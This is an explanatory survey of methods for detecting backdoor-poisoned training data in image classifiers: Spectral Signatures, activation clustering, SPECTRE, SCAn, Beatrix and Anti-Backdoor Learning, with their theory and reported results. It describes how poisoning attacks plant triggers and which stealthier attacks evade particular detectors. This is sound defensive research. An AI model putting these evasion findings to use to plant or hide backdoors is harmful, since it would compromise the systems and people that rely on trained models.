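# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training samples from training dynamics and internal representations

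## Backdoor poisoning and the task of detecting it

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern or feature chosen by the attacker. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, where the usual backdoor makes the model assign any image containing the trigger to one label, the target class. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe a driving system that reads a stop sign as an 80 km/h speed limit when the sign has a note stuck to it.

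An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with training code or a finished model's weights. The best-studied method, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small part of the data that someone else will train on. Developers often collect that data from the web or from volunteers, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets they use.

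Ordinary poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across the board, which alerts the owner, but a backdoor leaves accuracy intact. Gao and colleagues point out that the owner of a backdoored model can't find the problem by measuring accuracy on held-out test images, because those images don't contain the trigger. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is a change computed, usually separately for each input, to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

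Gu and colleagues described the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, in 2017, and the first defences followed a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys 183 papers on defences. Documented real-world attacks are much rarer. NIST lists three poisoning incidents, which hit Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and it mentions no trigger in any of them. The evidence on detection therefore comes mostly from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

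### How training turns poison into a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, split evenly between ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of the training images and the target class is airplane. The poisoning rate is then 1%. This example is typical, since Abad and colleagues found that defence papers use CIFAR-10 more than any other dataset and that 1% and 5% are the most common poisoning rates. It may also favour the defender, because CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector with mathematical guarantees, reports that attacks succeed more easily and existing defences detect less when some classes are far larger than others.

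A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an image (3,072 numbers in CIFAR-10) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, the activations, and the last layer gives a score for each class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write the whole as

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(L(R(x))\big),$$

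where $L$ is the last layer and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. $R(x)$ is the vector of activations just before the last layer, and it is called the representation of the image $x$. Other layers have representations too. In ResNet-18, a common image network, this one has 512 numbers, and they are all that the last layer has to go on when it picks a class.

Training starts from random weights and a measure of error, the loss. For a single image the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the image's label. It is about 2.3 for a network that spreads its bets evenly over ten classes and about 0.01 for one that gives the label 99%. The goal is to find the weights $\theta$ with the smallest total loss over all $N$ training samples:

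$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, F(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

In each gradient step, the training program takes a batch of, say, 128 images, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. About 390 steps take the network through all 50,000 images once. This is one epoch, and training runs for many epochs. A sample's loss trajectory is the sequence of its loss values over training.

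This procedure does not check whether labels are correct. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to 500 pictures from the other nine classes and relabels them all as airplanes. The airplane class then has 5,500 images, 9% of them poisoned. A network that has learned to recognise frogs gives a frog with the trigger a very low probability of being an airplane. If that probability is 0.001, this one image adds 6.9 to the total loss, as much as nearly 700 well-fitted clean images. Gradient steps will reduce that loss. The network could memorise the 500 pictures one by one, but it can fit them all at once by learning the backdoor, a shortcut rule that leads from the trigger to "airplane". This rule barely raises the loss on the clean images, because none of them has the trigger.

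Tang and colleagues tested whether the trigger alone is enough to make a poisoned network predict the target label. They trained classifiers on poisoned traffic-sign data, then put the trigger on random images that contained no traffic signs. The classifiers assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class. Their accuracy on ordinary signs stayed between 96.0% and 96.7%.

Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. With $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger and $y_t$ for the target class, Abbasi and colleagues define them as

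$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[F(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[F(T(x)) = y_t],$$

where $F(x)$ now stands for the class with the highest probability. A successful backdoor has an ASR near 100% and barely moves clean accuracy. Zero isn't quite the right baseline for ASR, though. Over the whole CIFAR-10 test set a clean model would score about 10%, because a tenth of the images are airplanes to begin with.

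### Types of attack

Attacks differ in what the trigger looks like, which images it works on, and whether the labels are false. These types matter most for detection:

- BadNets uses a fixed patch, the same small mark on every image.
- A blended attack uses a pattern mixed into the picture.
- WaNet uses a slight warping of the image, so there is no added mark to find.
- A sample-specific attack uses a trigger that varies from image to image.
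- A source-specific attack such as TaCT has a trigger that works only on images from certain classes.
- A clean-label attack leaves the labels of its poisoned samples correct, so the poison consists of real members of the target class.

These types of attack overlap. For example, BAAT is both clean-label and sample-specific. It is one of twelve attacks that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used to test their detector in *SCR*.

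Dirty-label attacks change the labels of the altered samples to the target class. A person checking the images labelled "airplane" could in principle spot one, such as a picture of a frog. Clean-label attacks alter samples that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct and they pass that inspection. They are also a more realistic threat in some settings, because attackers often can't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware datasets, which may get their labels from antivirus software. But clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, because the network can already use an image's ordinary features to predict its label, so the loss pushes it much less towards the trigger. Yang and colleagues had to leave three of their four clean-label attacks out of the tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets with more classes, because no configuration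 they tried reached an ASR above 80%.

Clean-label attacks also make the poisoning rate easy to misread. If all 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 are genuine airplanes, they make up 1% of the training set but 10% of their class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a clean-label attack would have to poison every image in the target class to reach 1% of the training set.

Some attacks add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, to the poison. These samples contradict the simple rule that the trigger means "airplane", so the network has to learn a narrower rule in which the trigger counts only together with other content. In one source-specific attack with cover samples, Tang and colleagues found that the model classified 97% of triggered images from the chosen source class as the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. This makes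 detection harder, because the trigger no longer determines the prediction by itself and so leaves a weaker mark on the representation. Yang and colleagues report the share of cover samples separately from the poisoning rate. The cover share can be the larger of the two, as in their WaNet test on CIFAR-10, which has 5% poison and 10% cover.

### What a defender is trying to find, and with what

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the inputs the model receives in use. The subjects here are sample-level detection, which flags poisoned training samples, and model-level detection, which decides whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Catching triggered inputs in use is a separate problem in which every decision has a time limit.

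In the running example, a sample-level detector gives 50,000 verdicts, one per image. The defender can then remove the flagged images and retrain on the rest, which is called purification. A model-level detector gives one verdict on the whole model, sometimes with a suspected target class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) addresses both whether the model is backdoored and, if so, which class the attacker targeted. A positive verdict is grounds for rejecting or repairing the model, but it doesn't identify which samples are poisoned. A list of flagged samples also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since a detector may flag some images in any dataset. Gao and colleagues complained in 2020 that most studies of data inspection didn't report what their methods flag when the data is clean.

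To detect individual poisoned samples, a defender often first trains a network on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor present, and then uses that network to examine the samples. This network need not be the one that is deployed. Yang and colleagues work this way.

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what each side can do and know, differs between sample-level and model-level detection. In sample-level detection, the attacker supplies data. Yang and colleagues assume a malicious contributor who can alter some images and, if the attack requires it, their labels, but who has no control over the training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) lets the attacker change the whole dataset at will before releasing it, but without knowing the victim's architecture or loss function. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture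 and the training settings, and perhaps the defence as well. An attacker who knows the defence can design the poison around it, but only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider such an adaptive attacker. In model-level detection, whoever supplied the model may have run the training or edited the weights directly, and there may never have been any poisoned data to inspect.

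Detectors differ in what they require of the defender. All sample-level detectors need the training data, by definition, and many also need control of the training, so that the defender can record losses or change how the network learns. *Decoy Shortcuts* assumes that the defender has both, but has no additional samples and doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned. Other detectors also need a clean reference set, a small collection of samples that the defender has verified. Yang and colleagues use 30 images per class by default, or 300 for CIFAR-10, while Tang and colleagues tried sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 would mean 500 to 5,000 images. One person could check the labels of 300 images in an afternoon, but may not be able to rule out an invisible trigger, so the set should come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

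Defenders with the least access include those who have downloaded a model and have only its weights. *Head Random Probing* assumes slightly less access. Its defender has no data of any kind, knows the architecture, and can query the model's final part for outputs but cannot see that part's weights or gradients. In all these settings, defenders seldom know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or even whether an attack took place.

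### How to score a detector

Sample-level detection has three main performance measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

In the running example, a detector with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 2% finds 480 of the 500 poisoned images but also flags 990 of the 49,500 clean ones. Only 480 of the 1,470 flagged images are poisoned, a precision of about 33%. Because poisoned images are rare, most of the images a detector flags can be clean even when its TPR is high and its FPR is low.

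How much these errors matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged samples. Discarding them all removes 2% of the clean data, which probably won't hurt the classifier much unless the losses are concentrated in one class. The 20 poisoned images left in the training set may be a bigger problem. Detection rates don't show whether those images are enough to plant the backdoor, so the defender needs to retrain on the purified data and measure ASR and clean accuracy again.

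Researchers compute TPR and FPR for model-level detectors over models instead of samples. They assemble a collection of clean and backdoored models and count how many of each the detector flags.

### Why poison might be visible at all

A detector could plausibly pick out poisoned samples without knowing the trigger, for two broad reasons. The first is that the network learns them differently. Clean airplanes vary in shape, angle and background, so the network needs many features to recognise them all, whereas it needs only the shortcut to fit the 500 poisoned images in the example. The loss on poisoned images may therefore fall at a different time or to a different level from the loss on clean ones, and the network may go on fitting them under conditions in which it can no longer fit clean images. A detector called Confusion Training relies on this last possibility. As Yang and colleagues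 summarise it, the defender feeds the network mislabelled clean samples during training, which makes benign samples hard to fit while poisoned ones stay easy.

However, whether poisoned samples have lower or higher loss than clean ones depends on how the defender trains the model. Gao and colleagues describe a defence by Du and colleagues that trains with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit each sample's influence on the model. The noise makes it hard for the model to learn rare samples, so the poisoned ones stand out by their *higher* loss. The tests used only MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits.

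The other reason is that the network represents poisoned samples differently. If it relies on the trigger to classify a triggered frog as an airplane, the frog's representation may differ from a clean airplane's despite their shared label. Tang and colleagues saw this in their traffic-sign networks. When they plotted representations in two dimensions, triggered images from two unrelated classes partly overlapped but stayed apart from clean images of the target class. The assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form distinct groups is called latent separability. It is contested, and Tang and colleagues designed their source-specific attack to break it.

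Neither reason guarantees detection. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If a tenth of the airplane photographs came from one agency and bore its watermark, a network might well learn that the watermark means "airplane". It would learn this quickly and represent it distinctly, for the same reasons as it would a trigger. The watermark differs from a trigger only in the intention behind it, which can't be determined from the pixels. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and search for the training samples that carry it.

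## Spectral Signatures: outliers in a trained network's features

If a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, it may also be the feature that varies most among samples of the target class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) builds a detector on this idea. The defender needs the training data, the means to train a network on it, and an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. Unlike SCR, which measures how far samples deviate from a small set of verified clean ones, the method needs no such set.

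### How the method works

The defender trains a network on the suspect data, poison included, then runs every training image through it and records the image's representation at a late layer. The next steps take one label at a time, since any class could be the target class:

1. Average the representations of the $n$ samples that have this label, $\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i)$.
2. Subtract $\bar R$ from each representation and stack the results into a matrix with one row per sample.
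3. Compute the top right singular vector $v$ of this matrix. It has length 1 and points in the direction along which the samples are most spread out.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound on the number of poisoned samples.

Finally, the defender retrains the network from new random weights on the remaining data. The scores are squares because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the poisoned samples could lie at either end of the line.

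The number of samples removed depends only on the defender's guess of how many are poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 example with 500 poisoned airplanes, a defender who guesses correctly removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 of the 50,000. Even if these include all 500 poisoned images, the FPR is 14% and the precision is below 7%. With the same guess, the defender would remove as many images from a clean dataset, so the removals are not evidence of an attack.

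### When the poison stands out

Tran and colleagues state exactly what has to be true of the representations for this to work. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean representations in a class, $W$ the distribution of poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class. The whole class then follows the mixture $F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$. Let $\mu_F$ be its mean and $v$ the direction in which it varies most. $D$ and $W$ are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if there is a threshold $t > 0$ with

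$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon.$$

$\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle$ is the distance of a sample from the mean, measured along $v$. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the definition requires that fewer than 5% of the clean samples lie further out than $t$, and that fewer than 5% of the poisoned samples lie closer in. Because clean samples are far more numerous, nearly as many clean samples as poisoned ones could still lie beyond $t$. In the worst case, a defender who removes 1.5 times the amount of poison would miss about half of it.

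Tran and colleagues then prove a sufficient condition. If the variance of both groups is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, they are separable whenever the squared distance between their means is large enough:

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof relies on how the poison changes the covariance matrix, which records the variance of the class in every direction. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two means and $d$ for its length. The covariance of the mixture is

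$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along the line between the means, and nothing to the variance at right angles to it. If this addition is big enough, $v$ points roughly along that line, and the poisoned samples get high scores.

Suppose the means lie $d = 10$ apart and both groups have variance 1 along the line between them. With 5% poison, the added variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 4.75$, for a total of 5.75. With 1% poison, it is 0.99, for a total of 1.99. That would still be the largest variance if the clean images had variance 1 in every other direction, but real classes vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose airplanes have variance 4 along a direction that reflects whether they were photographed from the side or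 the front. The variance along the trigger direction is larger than this with 5% poison but smaller with 1%. In the 1% case, $v$ therefore points along the camera-angle direction, and the defender removes airplanes photographed from unusual angles.

Each poisoned image still lies about ten standard deviations from the clean mean in the trigger direction, but there are too few of them to determine where $v$ points.

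The sufficient condition is stricter than necessary in this example. Even with variance 1 in every direction, $d = 10$ satisfies it only at 6% poison or more, so the 5% case narrowly fails the condition even though $v$ points in the right direction. Tran and colleagues note that they did not try to find the best constant.

### The 2018 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. In each attack they took images from one class, added a mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) and labelled them as another class, the target. They used eight pairs of classes and added 250 or 500 poisoned images, which is 5% or 10% of the target class's 5,000 clean images.

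The main results cover sixteen runs. In nine of them, the removal step left no poison. The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned airplanes in the bird class, but the ASR after retraining was still only 2.0%, against 1.2% for a network trained without poison. In all sixteen runs, the retrained network's ASR was within one percentage point of such a baseline, and its clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

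The runs that left the most poisoned images after removal also had the weakest backdoors before it. The ASR before removal was 74% in the run that left 57 images and 83% in the one that left 24, while every run above 95% left none. A network that has only partly learned a trigger probably doesn't represent it strongly either. This helps the defender as long as the attacks that escape detection are also ineffective.

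The singular values fit the theory. For clean cat images, the two largest were 1,017 and 892. After Tran and colleagues added poisoned car images to the class, the largest rose to 1,884 and the second-largest was 1,031, close to the old maximum. The poison had added one dominant direction and left the others roughly unchanged. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, and neither did the length of the representation vectors or their projection onto a random direction.

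Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to try to hide the signal in natural variation. The method still left at most six poisoned images in any of sixteen runs, whether the poison was cars labelled as pets or pets labelled as cars.

These results are strong, but the attacks were easy to detect because every trigger was a small fixed mark, every poisoned label was false, and there were many poisoned images. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, added 125 images with a single-pixel trigger to one CIFAR-10 class, half the smallest dose in these experiments. That was enough for an ASR of 63%, and Spectral Signatures caught none of the poisoned images.

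### The PiDAn test

More poison doesn't always make detection easier. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested Spectral Signatures as a baseline for their own detector. They took 800 photographs from each of 20 ImageNet classes, added 400 poisoned images to the target class, and removed the 15% of samples with the highest scores. Across ten pairs of source and target classes, this caught between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned images. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, it caught between 23 and 215 of 800. The retrained networks still had ASRs between 55% and 97% on the ImageNet subset and between 76% and 94% on GTSRB.

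The test was harsher than necessary. The target class in the ImageNet subset had 1,200 images, so removing 15% meant removing 180, and even a perfect ranking would have caught only 45% of the poison. In the best pair, 174 of those 180 removals would have been correct. Under the original rule, a defender who knew the amount of poison would have removed 600 images.

The removal limit doesn't explain the pairs where the method did badly, though. A third of the class was poisoned, so removing 180 images at random would have caught about 60. The method caught none in one pair and 56 in another. Its ranking went from almost perfect to worse than chance when only the choice of classes changed. Wang and colleagues used three types of attack and don't say which one this comparison involved, so it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from stealthier triggers.

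### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two groups instead of one direction. They also train on the suspect data and examine each class separately. They take the activations of the last hidden layer and compress them to ten numbers per sample with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Then they split the class with two-means clustering. This algorithm places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its samples, until nothing changes.

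The defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison, because the sizes of the groups come from the data. But two-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to do so:

- *Reclassification.* Retrain the network without the suspect group and see how the new network classifies it. Frogs that the attacker labelled as airplanes will mostly come out as frogs. If fewer images get their own label than get the most common other label, the group counts as poisoned.
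- *Relative size.* In their tests clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison mostly split 15/85.
- *Silhouette score.* This number measures how much closer samples lie to their own group than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

They found reclassification the most reliable, but it depends on the poisoned samples having false labels. After a clean-label attack, a new network would probably classify the poisoned airplanes as airplanes, so the method would miss the poisoned group.

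Chen and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on a set of US traffic signs and a set of film reviews. It also worked on a version of the pets test, in which they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. Their explanation is that training requires a network to distinguish the poison's original class from the class it is now labeled as, but not to learn differences within a class.

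In all these tests the poison made up at least about a tenth of its class, and often a third. With less poison, clustering fails for much the same reason as Spectral Signatures does. Two-means splits the samples so as to minimize the average squared distance between them and their centres. Giving the poison its own centre reduces that average by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$, the same quantity as before. Splitting a bell-shaped spread of variance $s^2$ down the middle reduces it by $(2/\pi)s^2$, which is about 2.5 for the camera angle, whose variance is 4. In the airplane example, two-means will therefore separate the poison when it makes up 5% of the class (4.75 against 2.5), but at 1% (0.99 against 2.5) it will separate side views from front views instead.

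Later tests found failures of this sort. Hayase and colleagues gave clustering an unfair advantage by specifying which of the two groups contained more poison, but it still caught only 54 of 250 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean features don't separate well. Wang and colleagues found that a silhouette score threshold of 0.10 flagged about half of the poisoned classes and nearly 40% of the clean ones on their ImageNet subset. Raising the threshold to 0.15 eliminated almost all the false alarms but also almost all the detections.

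### SPECTRE: restoring the faded signal

In the airplane example, the defender could still find the 1% of poison by knowing how much clean airplanes normally vary in each direction. A variance of 4 is normal for the camera angle, while 1.99 is twice the normal value for the trigger direction. SPECTRE, the detector that Hayase and colleagues propose, makes this comparison. It estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean samples and then whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean samples have variance 1 in every direction:

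$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu),$$

where $h$ is the representation of a sample. The camera angle shrinks from 4 to 1. The trigger direction stays at 1.99 and now has the largest variance.

But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. If they calculate the covariance from the whole class, the poison counts as normal variation, and whitening scales the variance along the trigger direction to 1, as it does in every other direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which gives nearly the same result even if a small share of the samples are bad. The estimator assumes that the clean data follows a Gaussian distribution. It computes a covariance, checks whether the spread of the samples matches a Gaussian with that covariance, discards the samples that cause any mismatch, and repeats until the remaining samples fit.

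*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs theoretical cases in which SPECTRE's filter never lowers the poisoned share of the data if the defender skips whitening or whitens with an ordinary covariance estimate instead of a robust one. The effect was smaller in practice. Of 250 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues caught 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening.

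The number of samples needed for a robust covariance estimate also grows as the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto the $k$ directions of largest variance. The projection may miss the trigger direction if $k$ is too small, and it includes directions in which the clean data is far from Gaussian if $k$ is too large. Keeping $k$ at 20 caught 77% of the poison on average but none in some attacks. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values and keep the one that makes the outlier scores largest on average, which caught 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. They choose the suspected target class the same way, and this picked the right class in every attack with an ASR above 33%.

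The scores themselves also differ from those of Spectral Signatures. Instead of measuring each sample along one direction, SPECTRE uses a weighted average over all of them:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whole class after whitening, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest variance in any direction, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(Q)$ is the sum of the weights. Setting $\alpha = 0$ weights all directions equally, and $\alpha = \infty$ uses only the top one. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with normal variance. This intermediate value helps when the poison is spread over several directions. In an attack with two different trigger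 pixels and 250 poisoned images, using only the top direction missed 97 of the poisoned images, weighting all directions equally missed 69, and $\alpha = 4$ missed 30.

Hayase and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned, and the last three columns of the table show how many of the removed images were poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned images | ASR without defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
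|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 93% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |

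In the single-pixel rows, the signal fades as the variance formula predicts. But detection doesn't depend only on the amount of poison. Spectral Signatures caught only 19 of 500 images that carried a faint periodic pattern, and this attack worked better than the single-pixel one. So a backdoor that escapes detection isn't necessarily weak. SPECTRE also fails when there are too few poisoned images, but in most of these tests the attack had already stopped working by then. With 15 single-pixel images, for instance, it caught none, and the ASR was already close to zero.

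All the rows for pixels and periodic patterns use trucks labelled as deer, and the choice of classes matters here too. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs. With one trigger pixel, SPECTRE caught at least 118 of 125 poisoned images for every pair. With three pixels and the same amount of poison, it caught at most one image for three of the pairs, and their retrained networks had ASRs between 21% and 67%. They suspect that for these pairs the clean and poisoned representations had already merged in an earlier layer. Whitening can't fix this because it only amplifies differences still present in the layer the defender examines.

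SPECTRE also shares a weakness with the older method, because the defender must estimate how many samples are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues report, however, that the results aren't sensitive to how many samples the defender removes.

### SCAn and Beatrix

SCAn, the detector by Tang and colleagues, treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all members of a class share, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. It assumes that variation has the same distribution in every class, so it estimates that distribution from all classes together, and poison in a single class can barely distort the estimate. It then tests whether one group or two fit each class better. Wang and colleagues found that SCAn identified the poisoned class well, with detection rates between 83% and 100%, but was poor at picking out the poisoned samples within it. On GTSRB it flagged about a third of the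 poisoned images and half of the clean ones.

Beatrix, the detector in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), uses Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of activations. These matrices can reveal an unusual combination of features even when each feature's value is normal.

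## Anti-Backdoor Learning and HARVEY: samples with unusually low loss

Spectral Signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE examine a network after training, when it has fitted nearly all its samples, poisoned or not, whereas loss-based detectors examine it during training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%, and plotted the average loss on clean and on poisoned images. Under every attack, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs. Under six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs.

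We would expect this if the trigger is a shortcut. With BadNets, the loss also fell faster when there was more poison. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid this weakness, because a trigger the network learns slowly would produce a weak backdoor or require more poison. Their data only partly supports this argument. The three slower attacks were SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which target the network's internal features. FC reached an ASR of only 89%, but SIG and LBA both reached 99%.

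### Holding the clean samples back

Li and colleagues found that a defender can't just remove the samples with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, even though their average loss is low, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore keeps the loss on clean images from falling too far. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the usual loss $\ell$ with

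$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big].$$

While a sample's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, training proceeds as usual. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign of the gradient step flips, which pushes the loss back up. Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss when the model gives the sample's label a probability of about 61% ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$). The loss on clean images stays near this threshold, while the loss on poisoned images drops below it.

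Li and colleagues explain this by how quickly the loss falls. The shape of the loss function probably also contributes, because the gradient on a label's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. At the threshold, $1-p$ is 0.39, but for a sample that has already reached 99% it is only 0.01. A sample whose loss drops far below the threshold in a few steps therefore has only a small gradient pushing it back.

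After epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. In a BadNets test with 10% poison, all 500 were poisoned. Without the modified loss, only 26% were, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Li and colleagues report these exact figures only for BadNets, which is one of the easiest attacks to detect. They also used activation clustering and Spectral Signatures to select 1% of the data under six attacks. Both methods had high precision on BadNets and on Trojan, another patch attack, but did poorly on the other four. ABL had the highest average precision.

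### Unlearning from a small sample

As a detector, ABL has very low recall by design. The BadNets test had 5,000 poisoned images, so isolating 500 gives a TPR of at most 10%. Removing those 500 and retraining from scratch left the ASR at 100%.

ABL uses them to unlearn the backdoor instead. It trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs, which restores clean accuracy and lets the network keep the backdoor. In the last 20 epochs, with a very small learning rate, it raises the loss on the isolated set $\hat{D}_b$. Li and colleagues write the objective, with $\hat{D}_c$ for the remaining data, as

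$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_b}[\ell].$$

All the poisoned images depend on the same link between trigger and target class, so breaking the link on 500 of them also breaks it for the other 4,500. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 3%.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly higher than without a defence but below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. ABL left the ASR at 0% for one clean-label attack, 16% for the Blend attack and 30% for CBA, which builds its trigger out of ordinary image content. Li and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble separating Blend samples from clean data because patterns that cover the whole image can also occur naturally.

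The unlearning step worked even at poisoning rates far higher than most attacks use. When half the training set was poisoned, unlearning 1% of the set reduced the ASR of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. When 70% was poisoned, two of the four attacks still had an ASR above 60%.

ABL isolates 1% of the data whether or not the data was attacked. On three clean datasets, this reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

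### Why no threshold splits the data exactly

ABL needs only a small, pure sample of the poison. Removing all the poison is harder, because some clean images are as easy to learn as poisoned ones. Suppose 2% of the clean images in the running example, such as white airplanes against a plain blue sky, have a loss as low as that of the poisoned images. They would outnumber the poisoned images about two to one, and any loss threshold that removes all the poison would also remove them.

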